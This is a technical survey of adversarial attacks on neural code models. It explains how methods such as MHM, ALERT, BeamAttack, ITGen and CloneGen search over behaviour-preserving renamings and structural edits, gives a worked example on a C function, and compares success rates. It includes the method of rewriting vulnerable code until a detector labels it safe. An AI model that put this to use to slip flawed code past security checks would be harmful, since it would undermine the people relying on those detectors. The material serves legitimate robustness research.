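# Generating adversarial source code by search, fuzzing and language models: how the methods work and how their success rates compare

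## Code models, behaviour-preserving edits and the search problem

A code model is a neural network that takes source code as input and outputs a judgement or description, such as whether a function contains a security flaw, whether two functions do the same job, who wrote a file, or what a method does in plain English. An adversarial example for such a model is a program rewritten so that it still computes the same thing, but the model's previously correct answer becomes wrong. This is possible because the same behaviour can be written in many ways, which *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, treats as a distinct attack surface. An attacker can fool an image classifier by shifting every pixel by an amount too small to see, but every change to a program is visible, and a careless one can stop it from compiling.

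The practical worry is security. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who keeps a vulnerability in the code and rewrites the program until a detector labels it safe. Model developers also use such programs as test cases and extra training data.

The victim model, whose prediction the attack tries to change, is usually small by the standards of 2026. Researchers typically take a pre-trained network and fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of a single task. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 papers published up to September 2024. Fifteen tested CodeBERT, a network pre-trained on both code and natural language, and only five tested a model of the GPT family. The choice of victims has changed little since. *Towards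 Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) still attacks CodeBERT and its contemporaries CodeGPT and CodeT5.

### Tasks and datasets

A clone detection model predicts whether two pieces of code do the same thing. The usual dataset is BigCloneBench, a collection of more than eight million pairs of Java methods that share one of 43 functions, such as copying a file. Its labels are unreliable because human judges only marked whether each method contained a function, and a script then paired the methods. Two methods can therefore count as clones just because both copy a file at some point. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025), in *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*, estimate that 93.9% of the pairs in the least textually similar category are mislabelled. An attack that changes the model's answer on a mislabelled pair from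 "clone" to "not clone" counts as a success even though the new answer is correct.

OJClone, the second clone dataset, pairs C programs that students submitted to an online judge. Two programs count as clones if they solve the same exercise. The programs come from POJ-104, a larger collection with 104 exercises and about 52,000 programs, according to *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense Methods for Deep Learning Models* (Pan, Ma and colleagues, 2026).

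Vulnerability detection is the task of deciding whether a function contains a security flaw. Devign is a dataset of C functions, each with a yes-or-no label. It shares its name with the graph neural network that *Devign* (2019) proposed for finding flaws in real source code. Juliet is a suite of C test cases, each vulnerable or benign. Part of it compiles and runs, so researchers can execute an edited program and compare its behaviour with the original's. Duan and colleagues report a Juliet split of 21,854 functions for training and 2,732 each for validation and testing. These figures match the rounded sizes that Pan and colleagues give for Devign, so it is uncertain which of the two datasets their classifiers were trained on.

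Authorship attribution means naming the programmer who wrote a piece of code. A common dataset for this task comes from the Google Code Jam programming contest and contains only 660 programs by 70 authors. Code summarisation means writing a short description of a function. CodeSearchNet supplies functions in six languages with their documentation, and attack papers mostly use its Java part.

### The problem stated formally

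Write M for the victim model and M_c(x) for its confidence that program x has label c. Take a program x with correct label y, and suppose the model gets it right. Let B(x) stand for all programs that behave exactly like x. The attacker wants an

x′ in B(x) such that argmax_c M_c(x′) ≠ y,

in words, a program with the same behaviour for which the model's top label is no longer the correct one. This is the non-targeted version. In a targeted attack the top label must equal some particular wrong label that the attacker picked beforehand. For clone detection the attacker edits one function of the pair and leaves the other alone. Summarisation has no single correct label, so Du and colleagues count a success when the model's summary drops to zero on BLEU-4, a score for overlap with a reference text in runs of up to four words.

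No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike, so there is no general way to check membership in B(x). Attacks therefore use rewriting rules that should leave behaviour unchanged. An edit made with such a rule is a behaviour-preserving edit (the papers say "semantic-preserving").

The standard measure of an attack is its attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = (attacked programs for which the attack finds a successful x′) ÷ (attacked programs).

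The attack success rate (ASR) normally excludes programs that the victim model already gets wrong. For example, a victim that is 96.32% accurate on 4,000 test pairs leaves about 3,853 pairs to attack, so flipping 1,000 answers gives an ASR of 26%. Papers differ in how they define both the numerator and the denominator, which sometimes changes the result substantially.

Papers measure the work an attack requires by the average number of queries per attacked program, where a query is one run of the victim model on one candidate program. An attack may change more of the model's answers only because it used more queries, so its success rate should be read alongside its query count.

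### One function and the ways to edit it

The following C function adds up the positive entries of an array.

```c
int sum_positive(int *data, int size) {
    int total = 0;
    int i;
    for (i = 0; i < size; i++) {
        if (data[i] > 0) {
            total += data[i];
        }
    }
    return total;
}
```

Even if an attacker keeps the function's name because other files may call it, they can still rename the four variables and make at least six other edits.

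| Family | In the original | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | `total` | `flag`, in all three places |
| Dead-code insertion | (nothing) | `if (0) { int unused = 0; }` |
| Control-flow rewriting | `for (i = 0; i < size; i++) { ... }` | `i = 0; while (i < size) { ... i++; }` |
| Statement reordering | `int total = 0; int i;` | `int i; int total = 0;` |
| Expression rewriting | `data[i] > 0` | `0 < data[i]` |
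| Expression rewriting | `total += data[i]` | `total = total + data[i]` |
| Expression rewriting | `i++` | `i += 1` |

Renaming a variable or function consistently throughout a program is identifier substitution. All the other rows are structural edits. With every edit in the table and a new name for each variable, the function becomes:

```c
int sum_positive(int *buffer, int count) {
    int k;
    int flag = 0;
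    if (0) { int unused = 0; }
    k = 0;
    while (k < count) {
        if (0 < buffer[k]) {
            flag = flag + buffer[k];
        }
        k += 1;
    }
    return flag;
}
```

Both versions return the same sum for every array. The difference hardly affects compilation, but a neural network that has learned to associate `total` with summing now has less evidence of what the code does.

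Renaming is the most common kind of transformation in the literature. Asgari and colleagues sorted 121 distinct transformations into families and found renaming in 86.5% of the papers, dead-code insertion in 64.5% and control-flow rewriting in 58%. Reordering and small expression rewrites fall mostly into a family they call trivial, which 36% of the papers used. Renaming is popular partly because a single edit can affect many places in the code. A new name for `i` changes six places in the function, while a flipped comparison changes one. Renaming is also relatively safe, because it needs little analysis beyond checking that the new name is free. Some other rules can change what a program does. Pan and colleagues include the promotion of `int` to `long` among 16 common equivalence rules, although it changes the result whenever the original computation overflows.

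### Why the attacker has to search

Suppose the attacker has a candidate pool of 30 substitute names for each of the four variables. Each variable then has 31 options, counting the old name, and each of the six structural edits is either present or absent. If no name occurs in two pools, so that two variables never end up with the same name, the number of versions is

31⁴ × 2⁶ = 923,521 × 64 = 59,105,344.

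At a hundred queries a second, trying every combination would take almost seven days for this one ten-line function, and about 75 years for a test set of 4,000 functions like it. The count is also conservative, because the dead branch declares a variable, `unused`, whose name can vary too. With 30 possible names for it, the total is 31⁵ × 2⁵, or about 916 million. Real functions have more variables and more places to insert code.

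Published attacks try only a tiny fraction of the possible versions of a program. Du and colleagues ran five attacks against three pre-trained models on clone detection, vulnerability detection and summarisation, and the average number of queries per program ranged from about 160 to 1,946. Even 1,946 queries would cover only one in 30,000 versions of the function above. The methods differ mostly in how they choose which few hundred or few thousand versions to try, and that choice depends on what the attacker can observe.

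### What the attacker can observe

With gradient access, also called white-box access, the attacker has the victim model's weights and can compute how changing the input would affect the model's error. A single backward pass approximately ranks every name in the vocabulary as a replacement for `total`.

Score-based access gives the attacker only the confidence the victim assigns to each label. Testing thirty substitutes for `total` takes thirty queries, and the attacker can then keep the one that most lowers confidence in the correct label. Search methods often use this drop in confidence as the fitness, the quantity they try to increase.

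Label-only access gives the attacker the least information, because each query returns only the predicted label. Most of the thirty queries will return the same label as before, so the attacker has no basis for preferring one name over another until the label changes.

Which of these settings is realistic depends on the model under attack. *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025) rules out gradient attacks on closed models such as ChatGPT, because their providers sell access through an interface that exposes neither weights nor gradients. Asgari and colleagues add that many industrial models return only final predictions or the raw scores behind them. Most code attacks since 2020 assume score-based access. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the search also needs the correct label y to measure progress, so their experiments test robustness under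 controlled conditions and do not simulate an attacker who doesn't know the label.

Papers use "black-box" for attacks that see the victim model's scores, for attacks that see only its labels, and occasionally for attacks with more access. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) objects that ALERT, a well-known renaming attack from 2022, is presented as black-box but relies on substantial knowledge of the victim's architecture and on internal functions of the underlying pre-trained model, which would make it grey-box.

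### Two early formulations: DAMP and the k-edit adversary

The problem took its current shape around 2020, when researchers assumed access to the model's gradients. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) introduced DAMP (Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs), which adapts a technique from image attacks to variable names. DAMP holds the network's weights fixed and adjusts the input, whereas training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error.

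The difficulty is that a name is not a quantity one can nudge. Networks store each name as an index into a table, and the derivative with respect to an index is zero almost everywhere. DAMP represents the name instead as a one-hot vector v, as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the position of the current name and 0 everywhere else. For a non-targeted attack it then computes

v′ = v + η ∇ᵥ J(θ, x, y),

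where J is the model's training loss, θ its weights and η a step size. The step moves v in the direction that raises the loss on the correct label. For a targeted attack the sign is negative and the attacker's chosen label replaces y. The result v′ is no longer one-hot, so DAMP takes the name with the largest entry, renames the variable throughout the program, and runs the model to see whether the answer has changed. If not, it repeats the step from the new name. To insert dead code, it adds an unused variable and optimises that variable's name in the same way.

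The attacks mainly targeted code2vec, which predicts a Java method's name from its body. In one example, code2vec correctly labelled a sorting routine `sort` with 98.54% confidence. Renaming the variable `array` to `ttypes` changed the prediction to `contains`, with 99.97% confidence.

Among methods that code2vec originally named correctly, DAMP changed the prediction in 94% of cases by renaming one variable and in 78% by adding an unused one. Random names succeeded in 66% of cases with the same number of attempts, so much of the 94% reflects how fragile code2vec was rather than the benefit of using the gradient. DAMP was less successful against two graph neural networks that had to choose the right variable for a blank from at most a handful of candidates, changing 42% and 16% of their answers. Yefet and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could develop adversarial programs on a surrogate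 model they controlled and then use them against the real victim, but found no significant evidence that the programs transferred between models.

DAMP makes one edit per program, and its gradient step applies only to names. Swapping two statements is a yes-or-no decision with no derivative. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, widened the problem to edit sequences, ordered lists of edits to one program. Their k-adversary may apply any k transformations from a fixed set, each with its own parameters such as a new name. Writing q for such a sequence, q(x) for the program it produces and Qᵏ for all sequences of length k, the adversary solves

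max L(w, q(x), y) over all q in Qᵏ,

where L is the loss of a model with weights w. The method splits the work in two. It first enumerates sequences of transformations and applies them with the names left blank, which yields a "sketch", for instance `if (false) { int ____ = 0; }` at the top of the method. A gradient step similar to DAMP's then fills the blanks.

Trying every sequence of transformations soon becomes impractical. Eight transformations give 8⁵ = 32,768 sequences of length five for each program, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues sampled ten at random. Sampling fifty made the attack only slightly stronger. They also proved that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Their proof uses an artificial transformation that advances a set of simple automata by one step, so that finding the best sequence amounts to finding an input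 that all the automata accept. This gives strong reason to doubt that an efficient method exists for every possible set of transformations, but it reveals little about how hard it is to fool a particular classifier with renamings and loop rewrites.

The experiments used method-name prediction and measured F1, a score for how well the predicted words match the real name, rather than ASR. On one Java dataset, a standard sequence model's F1 fell from 37.8 to 23.3 after one edit and to 11.5 after five. With random names in the blanks, the scores were 29.5 and 18.8, so both the longer sequence and the better names contributed. Unrolling a `while` loop had no effect on this model on its own but made other attacks stronger when combined with them. An attacker who tests edits one at a time and keeps only those that work alone would therefore discard some that help in combination.

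## Greedy, sampling and genetic search over variable names

Score-based renaming attacks differ mainly in how they use the change in the victim model's confidence after each trial name. MHM, the baseline for most later work, tries random renamings and usually keeps the ones that lower that confidence.

### MHM: random renaming with an acceptance test

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, treated the search as a sampling problem. Their Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM) repeats three steps:

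1. Pick one of the variables or functions that the program defines, all with equal probability.
2. Pick a new name at random from a candidate pool drawn from the dataset's vocabulary, leaving out names the program already defines.
3. Apply the renaming, query the victim, and accept or reject the new program at random.

If x is the current program and x′ the proposed one, the probability of acceptance is

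α = min{1, (1 − M_y(x′)) / (1 − M_y(x))},

where M_y is again the victim's confidence in the correct label. Suppose that confidence is now 0.80. A renaming that lowers it to 0.70 gives a ratio of 0.30/0.20, which exceeds 1, so MHM always accepts it. A renaming that raises it to 0.90 gives 0.10/0.20, and MHM accepts it half the time. One that raises it to 0.98 still has a one in ten chance.

MHM accepts some worse programs because Metropolis-Hastings draws samples from a chosen distribution rather than searching for a maximum. Zhang and colleagues chose a distribution in which each valid program has a probability proportional to 1 − M_y(x). The general acceptance formula also contains the probabilities of proposing the move and its reverse, but Zhang and colleagues treat these as equal and cancel them because both proposals are uniform draws. A sampler that never moved to a worse program would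 get stuck and could not visit programs in the right proportions. Accepting worse programs also helps the attacker, because MHM can undo a renaming that looked good on its own but blocks a better combination.

However, MHM only mildly favors programs that lower the victim's confidence. In the long run, it visits a program with confidence 0.10 only 1.8 times as often as one with confidence 0.50. Much of its search therefore moves among programs that are no closer to fooling the victim.

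Zhang and colleagues attacked two networks trained to recognise which of the 104 POJ-104 exercises a program solves, using 1,000 correctly classified programs for each. MHM succeeded on 71.3% of programs against an LSTM, which reads code as a sequence of tokens, and on 92.1% against ASTNN, which reads its syntax tree. The attack succeeded more often against ASTNN even though ASTNN was more accurate on unedited programs (98.2% compared with 92.9%). In one example, renaming a variable from `sushu`, the Chinese word for "prime number" in Latin letters, to `maxindex` was enough to change the classification.

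The same experiment included a genetic algorithm designed for English text. It misled the LSTM on 92.5% of programs, but only 11.1% of the misleading programs were valid code, so its success rate was 10.3%. This result is weak evidence about genetic search itself, because the algorithm replaced words without regard to the rules of the programming language.

### ALERT: plausible names and a greedy pass

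MHM draws replacement names from its pool without regard to their meaning. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) shows a one-line C function in which MHM renames the parameter `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. A human reviewer would probably reject that name. The paper's own attack, ALERT, fools the same model by renaming `buffer` to `queue`.

ALERT generates candidate names with the pre-trained network that the victim was built from. This is either CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT, a related network that also learns how values flow between variables. Both were pre-trained to fill in hidden pieces of code. ALERT first splits a variable's name into the fragments that the network takes as input, so `index2dict` becomes `index`, `2` and `dict`. The network then uses the surrounding code to predict likely replacements for each fragment, and ALERT assembles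 60 candidate names for each place where the variable occurs.

Many names that fit the context mean something quite different from the original. ALERT therefore compares the network's internal vectors for each candidate and the old name, using cosine similarity, and keeps the 30 closest candidates. It merges the lists from all occurrences of the variable and removes duplicates, keywords and illegal names. ALERT renames only local variables that the code itself defines and initialises, and the new name must not already occur in the code.

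The next step is to decide which variable to rename first. ALERT replaces one occurrence at a time with a marker for an unknown word and records the drop in confidence:

IS_i = M_y(x) − M_y(x with token i unknown).

The importance of a variable is the sum of IS_i over all its occurrences. A loop counter that occurs six times with a drop of 0.02 each time scores 0.12, so it ranks above a variable that occurs three times with a drop of 0.03 each time, which scores 0.09. The four variables in the function `sum_positive` from the previous section occur 14 times in total, so ranking them takes 15 queries, one for each occurrence and one for the unedited program.

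This ranking saves some queries but hardly affects success, at least in beam search, which is similar to the greedy pass. In *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model*, Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that beam search had an average success rate of 46.1% with ALERT's ranking and 45.9% with a random order. The random order needed about 17% more queries.

The greedy pass starts with the most important variable and tries every substitute. If one changes the victim model's prediction, the attack ends. Otherwise, ALERT keeps the substitute that leaves the lowest confidence in the correct label and moves on to the next variable. With 30 substitutes for each of four variables, the pass needs at most 120 queries. The drawback is that ALERT never returns to a variable it has renamed.

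### The genetic pass, with one generation worked by hand

If the greedy pass fails, ALERT starts a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters a small population of candidate solutions. Each candidate, or chromosome, is a list of pairs of old and new names. The population has as many chromosomes as the program has variables. At the start, each chromosome renames just one variable, using the substitute that the greedy pass chose for it.

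ALERT creates 64 children in every generation. With probability 0.7 it makes a child by crossover, taking the pairs before a random cut from one parent and the pairs after it from another. Otherwise it mutates one parent by giving a randomly chosen variable a random substitute. Fitness is the usual drop in confidence, M_y(x) − M_y(x′). ALERT then pools parents and children and keeps the fittest, holding the population size constant.

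In the `sum_positive` example, a detector correctly labels the function safe with confidence 0.92 (all confidence values here are invented). The greedy pass renames `total` to `flag` (confidence falls to 0.80), `data` to `buffer` (0.71), `i` to `k` (0.66) and `size` to `count` (0.62). The detector has only two labels, so its answer changes only when confidence falls below 0.50. The greedy pass fails because confidence is still 0.62 after the last rename.

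The genetic pass starts from chromosomes A to D. To keep the example short, this generation has four children instead of 64. A dash means the variable keeps its old name.

| Chromosome | `data` | `size` | `total` | `i` | Confidence | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | `buffer` | – | – | – | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| B | – | `count` | – | – | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| C | – | – | `flag` | – | 0.80 | 0.12 |
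| D | – | – | – | `k` | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| E, crossover of A and C | `buffer` | – | `flag` | – | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| F, crossover of B and D | – | `count` | – | `k` | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| G, mutation of C | – | – | `flag` | `pos` | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| H, mutation of A | `arr` | – | – | – | 0.85 | 0.07 |

Both crossovers cut after `size`. G, E, C and A have the highest fitness and survive. If a mutation in the next generation changes G's replacement for `size` to `len` and confidence falls to 0.46, the detector's answer changes and the attack succeeds.

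The greedy pass could not have found this program because it renamed `data` to `buffer` before it reached `i` and had no way to undo that change. Renaming `i` to `pos` works well only if `data` keeps its old name. With `buffer` in place, `pos` lowered confidence only to 0.69, so the greedy pass chose `k` instead.

ALERT limits its genetic search to five generations per variable or ten in total, whichever is larger. With four variables, it can run up to 20 generations and produce 1,280 children, more than ten times the greedy pass's maximum of 120 queries.

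### ALERT's results

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT for vulnerability prediction on Devign, clone detection on BigCloneBench, and authorship attribution on the Google Code Jam programs. They excluded programs that the victim model already got wrong and programs with no local variables. For the comparison, they restricted MHM to ALERT's pool of names. The 2022 success rates were as follows.

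| Victim and task | MHM with ALERT's names | Greedy pass only | Full ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, vulnerability | 35.66% | 49.42% | 53.62% |
| CodeBERT, clones | 20.05% | 23.20% | 27.79% |
| CodeBERT, authorship | 19.27% | 30.28% | 35.78% |
| GraphCodeBERT, vulnerability | 55.17% | 71.98% | 76.95% |
| GraphCodeBERT, clones | 3.42% | 6.75% | 7.96% |
| GraphCodeBERT, authorship | 32.11% | 46.79% | 61.47% |

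Both attacks chose from the same pool of names, so the table is good evidence that ALERT searches that pool better than MHM does. It doesn't show that ALERT beats MHM as originally published. When Du and colleagues later gave MHM random names, MHM succeeded far more often than ALERT.

Most of ALERT's advantage over MHM comes from the greedy pass, which also used 82.57% fewer queries than MHM. Adding the genetic pass raised the average success rate by about five percentage points on CodeBERT and under seven on GraphCodeBERT, but nearly tripled the number of queries. Full ALERT still used 49.62% fewer queries than MHM.

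The results on two of the tasks call for caution. The vulnerability models were right only about 64% of the time on a yes-or-no question, so many of their correct answers may have been low-confidence predictions that almost any change to the code would flip. The authorship test set had just 132 files. The reported percentages match fractions with a denominator of 109, which would mean that the genetic pass fooled CodeBERT on only six more programs than the greedy pass (39 against 33).

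Yang and colleagues also asked four programmers who were not co-authors to judge whether the new names looked natural and preserved the original meaning. Each rated 100 short C snippets as altered by ALERT, by the original MHM and by MHM with ALERT's names, without knowing which method had produced each version. On a scale from 1 to 5, ALERT averaged 3.95. The original MHM's average was clearly lower, though the paper gives it as 2.18 in one place and 1.86 in another.

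MHM with ALERT's names scored only slightly below ALERT, so the improvement comes from the pool of names rather than the search. Because the raters saw the renamed variables highlighted next to the original code, their scores measure how well a name fits. They are weaker evidence of whether a reviewer who saw only the edited program would notice anything odd.

Both teams retrained the attacked models on adversarial programs but tested them differently. Zhang and colleagues ran MHM again on the retrained models, and its success rate fell from 71.3% to 46.4% on the LSTM and from 92.1% to 54.7% on ASTNN. Yang and colleagues report that retrained CodeBERT correctly classified 87.59% of ALERT's earlier adversarial programs. This test is weaker because an attacker would search for new names that fool the retrained model.

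### BeamAttack: several partial solutions at once

The greedy pass keeps only one partial renaming at a time. Beam search keeps the k best, extends each one, and then keeps the k best of the old and new versions. A renaming that ranks second at one step can therefore stay in the search and prove useful later. In BeamAttack, Du and colleagues combined beam search with a rule about where in the program to look first.

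They derived the rule by running MHM against CodeBERT on names in particular kinds of statement. In clone detection, renaming up to three identifiers in `for` statements succeeded on 26.05% of programs, compared with 11.26% for `return` statements. In vulnerability detection, renaming succeeded most often in `if` statements, at 21.07%, perhaps because programs often use `if` to check untrusted input. In summarisation, renaming the method itself and its parameters succeeded far more often than renaming anything else, at 88.81%.

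BeamAttack groups identifiers by statement type and works through the groups in order, spending more iterations on the promising ones. For each program in the beam and each identifier in the current group, it generates 30 substitutes with CodeBERT and picks the one that most lowers confidence in the correct label. It generates new substitutes each time because earlier renamings have changed the context CodeBERT uses to predict them. The beam holds two programs for clone detection, three for vulnerability detection and five for summarisation.

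After the last group, BeamAttack makes one more pass over the names it has already replaced. A substitute it discarded early on may now be the best choice because other names have changed. ALERT's greedy pass has no such step.

Du and colleagues compared BeamAttack with ALERT in 18 experiments, covering three models, three tasks and two datasets per task. BeamAttack had the higher success rate in all 18 and needed fewer queries in 15. It averaged 1,690 queries per program, 12% fewer than ALERT's 1,920.

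That is a small reduction for an attack that starts with information about which statements matter. Du and colleagues had also worked out the statement order on three of the six datasets in the comparison, which gave BeamAttack some advantage on those three, though it also won on the others. BeamAttack differs from ALERT in its statement order, beam, fresh substitutes and final pass, so the comparison can't show which of these produced the gain.

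### ITGen: learning from failed attempts

A greedy or beam search measures hundreds of variants and discards nearly all of them. ITGen, the attack that Huang, Sun and Yan (2025) present in *Iterative Generation of Adversarial Example for Deep Code Models*, uses the failed variants to choose what to try next. It represents each variant as a vector of bits and searches with Bayesian optimisation, a standard technique for problems in which every measurement takes a lot of time or computation.

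Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model that is quick to evaluate to the results so far. The model predicts a score for any untried variant and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The optimiser then measures the actual score of a variant whose prediction is either very promising, or fairly promising but uncertain, adds the result to its data, and refits the model.

Encoding names as bits makes this possible, even though names have no natural numerical order. For `sum_positive`, one could use 120 bits, one for each pairing of a variable with a substitute, and set a bit to 1 when the program uses that substitute for that variable. If several failed variants containing `flag` lowered the victim's confidence, the model would predict that other combinations with `flag` are worth trying. The search can also change several names at once, or change one back, so an early choice doesn't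 restrict later ones as it does in a greedy pass.

ITGen saves queries by ranking variants with the statistical model and running the victim only on the best of them. Huang and colleagues give more prominence to its success rate, which across nine victim models improved on ALERT's by an average of 47.98% and on BeamAttack's by 69.70%. If these are relative gains over average success rates, BeamAttack did worse than ALERT in their experiments, whereas Du and colleagues found the opposite in all 18 of theirs. Which of the two older attacks does better evidently depends on the victims and settings.

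### Where renaming stalls

These refinements are all meant to escape local optima, which are programs that no single further renaming would improve even though a better combination exists. The 2026 attack by Duan and colleagues includes a simpler remedy. At each step it tests every substitute for every variable not yet renamed and applies the best one, even if that raises the victim model's confidence in the correct label. It saves the best program found so far and stops only after a set number of consecutive steps without improvement. For four variables with 30 substitutes each, this takes up to 300 queries, compared with 120 for ALERT's greedy pass, and it still never renames a variable twice.

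Escaping local optima may matter less than the effort devoted to it suggests. Wen and colleagues measured average success rates of 45.14% for greedy search and 49.28% for genetic search when both drew from the same pool of names, but genetic search used 6.2 times as many queries. For about half the programs, neither search found a successful attack.

Some programs have too few names for any search to help. If a function has only one variable, the greedy pass already tries every version. Du and colleagues found that success and the number of queries both generally rise with the number of identifiers in a program. The statistics exclude programs with nothing to rename. In Yang and colleagues' authorship experiment, the victim model classified about 119 of the 132 test files correctly. If they attacked 109 of those, the other ten or so presumably had no eligible variable.

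The candidate pool also limits these attacks, and it appears to matter more than the search algorithm. Wen and colleagues built a second pool by comparing vectors for the whole program instead of just the variable name, and kept up to 90 names per variable instead of 30. With this pool, ALERT's success rate against CodeBERT on a code classification task rose from 60.47% to 70.21%. Averaged over their four tasks and three models, greedy search with the new pool had a success rate of 50.98%, slightly better than genetic search with the original pool, and used less than a quarter of the queries.

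Part of this gain probably comes from the new pool having three times as many names. The new names also looked less natural to three developers, who flagged between 21% and 35% of the programs using them as abnormal, compared with 6% to 10% for the old pool and at least 97% for random strings of letters. The benefit also depended on the task, since in clone detection the new pool lowered the genetic search's success rate from 16.82% to 13.46%, and random strings lowered it to 5.64%.

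A bigger pool of substitutes also takes more queries to test. *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* (2023) tries to avoid the extra queries by predicting good substitutes from the results of those already tested.

A better pool of candidate names or a better search seems unlikely to be enough against some victim models. On the Java part of the Juliet suite, Du and colleagues' BeamAttack succeeded on 0.17% of programs against CodeBERT, 0.85% against CodeGPT and 1.09% against PLBART, another pre-trained model. ALERT did worse on all three. These detectors' predictions evidently depended on something other than the names the attacks could change.

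## Search over sequences of structural edits

Structural edits let an attacker change programs whose names barely affect the victim model, but they complicate the search. Rewriting a loop can create a place for another rewrite, and two structural edits can cancel each other out, whereas renaming one variable leaves the others available for renaming. *Challenging Machine Learning-based Clone Detectors via Semantic-preserving Code Transformations* (2021) introduces a tool called CloneGen and compares four ways of choosing such edits, from random selection to reinforcement learning.

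### CloneGen's operators and bit vector

CloneGen edits a program, then tests whether clone detectors still match the new version with the original. Most of its 15 operators are structural.

| Operator | Example of the change |
|---|---|
| Rename variables and functions | `total` becomes `v1` |
| `for` to `while` | `for (i = 0; i < n; i++)` becomes a `while` loop |
| `while` to `for` | `while (i < n)` becomes `for (; i < n;)` |
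| `do` to `while` | the body appears once, then again inside a `while` loop |
| `else if` to nested `else` | `else if (b)` becomes `else { if (b) ... }` |
| Nested `else` to `else if` | the reverse |
| `switch` to `if` | each case becomes a branch |
| Flip a comparison | `a < b` becomes `b > a` |
| Expand a unary operation | `i++` becomes `i = i + 1` |
| Expand a compound assignment | `a += b` becomes `a = a + b` |
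| Disguise a constant | `0` becomes `8 - 8` |
| Split a definition | `int b = 0;` becomes `int b; b = 0;` |
| Add junk code | `if (0) return 0;` |
| Reorder statements | two independent statements swap places |
| Delete | comments and debugging output disappear |

Some of these operators can change what a program does, most obviously the one that deletes output.

CloneGen represents the possible edits as a bit vector, with one bit for each place where an operator applies. Setting a bit to 1 makes that edit. Excluding renaming and junk code, the `sum_positive` function has ten such places: one `for` loop, two comparisons, one `i++`, one `+=`, three zeros, one definition to split and one pair of declarations to swap. That gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions. The paper's own example program needs 45 bits, so it has about 35 trillion versions.

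A bit vector records which edits to make, but not their order. Its bits cover only places in the original program, so it can't represent an edit at a place that an earlier edit creates.

### Four ways to set the bits

Random search sets the bits at random, without feedback. The genetic algorithm recombines and mutates bit vectors, much as ALERT's genetic pass does with lists of names. Its fitness score is edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the original text into the new one, so it favours programs whose text differs most from the original.

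The third strategy, Markov chain Monte Carlo, is in the same family as MHM but targets perplexity instead of the victim model's confidence. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. CloneGen presumably uses it because unusual code should be harder for a detector to match.

The fourth strategy trains an agent by reinforcement learning. The agent applies a sequence of edits, receives numerical rewards, and gradually learns to prefer edits that lead to high rewards. Each choice can depend on the program that the earlier edits produced. Training uses proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that changes the agent's behaviour in small steps so that a few lucky results don't dominate. The reward comes from TextLSTM, a clone detector that processes code as a sequence of tokens. Roughly, the reward is higher when the edits make TextLSTM less likely to match the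 program with the original.

The experiment used the 52,000 programs of OJClone. The time each strategy took to generate its edited programs varied enormously.

| Strategy | What guides it | Generation time |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | nothing | 0.88 hours |
| Genetic algorithm | edit distance | 4.33 hours |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | perplexity | 20.70 hours |
| Reinforcement learning | TextLSTM's output | 168 hours |

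### Did the learned strategy win?

The paper tested the edited programs on TextLSTM, ASTNN and TBCCD, a detector that applies a convolutional network to syntax trees. It measured the damage by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported clones that are real) with recall (the share of real clones the detector reports). A lower F1 means more damage. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning was the most effective of the four strategies.

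The comparison can't show that reinforcement learning is the better search algorithm, because only the reinforcement learning agent received feedback from a detector. The genetic algorithm's objective was to make the text different, and the Monte Carlo search's was to control its perplexity. Any advantage the agent had could come from the detector's feedback, and a genetic algorithm that used TextLSTM's output as its fitness score might have done as well or better.

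The agent was trained against TextLSTM and also evaluated on it, so a low F1 on TextLSTM partly reflects that the agent learned to fool that particular model. Only ASTNN and TBCCD test whether its edits work on other detectors. The TextLSTM result is also uncertain because the paper's text gives an F1 of 0.421, while its results table gives 0.502.

The genetic algorithm's programs lowered TBCCD's F1 further than the reinforcement learning agent's did (0.739 compared with 0.863), and they took less than a thirtieth of the time to generate. The paper's figure of 32.9% for clones that evade detection also matches TBCCD's recall on the genetic algorithm's programs, not the agent's. Only the other two detectors can therefore support the claim that reinforcement learning is the best strategy, and one of them supplied the agent's reward.

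A simpler test in the same paper casts more doubt on the value of the search. Making every possible junk-code, constant and deletion edit, without any search, lowered TBCCD's F1 to 0.860, practically the same score as after a week of reinforcement learning.

The best evidence for the learned strategy comes from adversarial training. After the detectors had trained on edited programs, the agent's programs were the hardest for all three, including TBCCD. The agent's edits may be more varied or harder to learn to recognise. That would make them useful for testing a detector that has had adversarial training, which is a different advantage from fooling one that has never seen such edits.

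The 2023 journal version, which has the same title, repeats the ranking, but its abstract refers to three state-of-the-art machine-learning detectors and the preprint's refers to two. Other researchers would have difficulty repeating the comparison because the CloneGen repository provides the data for all four strategies but, in late 2025, still listed the search and reinforcement-learning code as not yet open source.

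The detectors CloneGen was tested against are old by current standards, but the task remains difficult. *Auto-SPT* (2025) describes detecting clones that behave alike but are written differently, accurately and at scale, as an open problem. It also notes that detectors find few of the real-world clones in GPTCloneBench, a newer benchmark.

### HogVul: particle swarm optimisation

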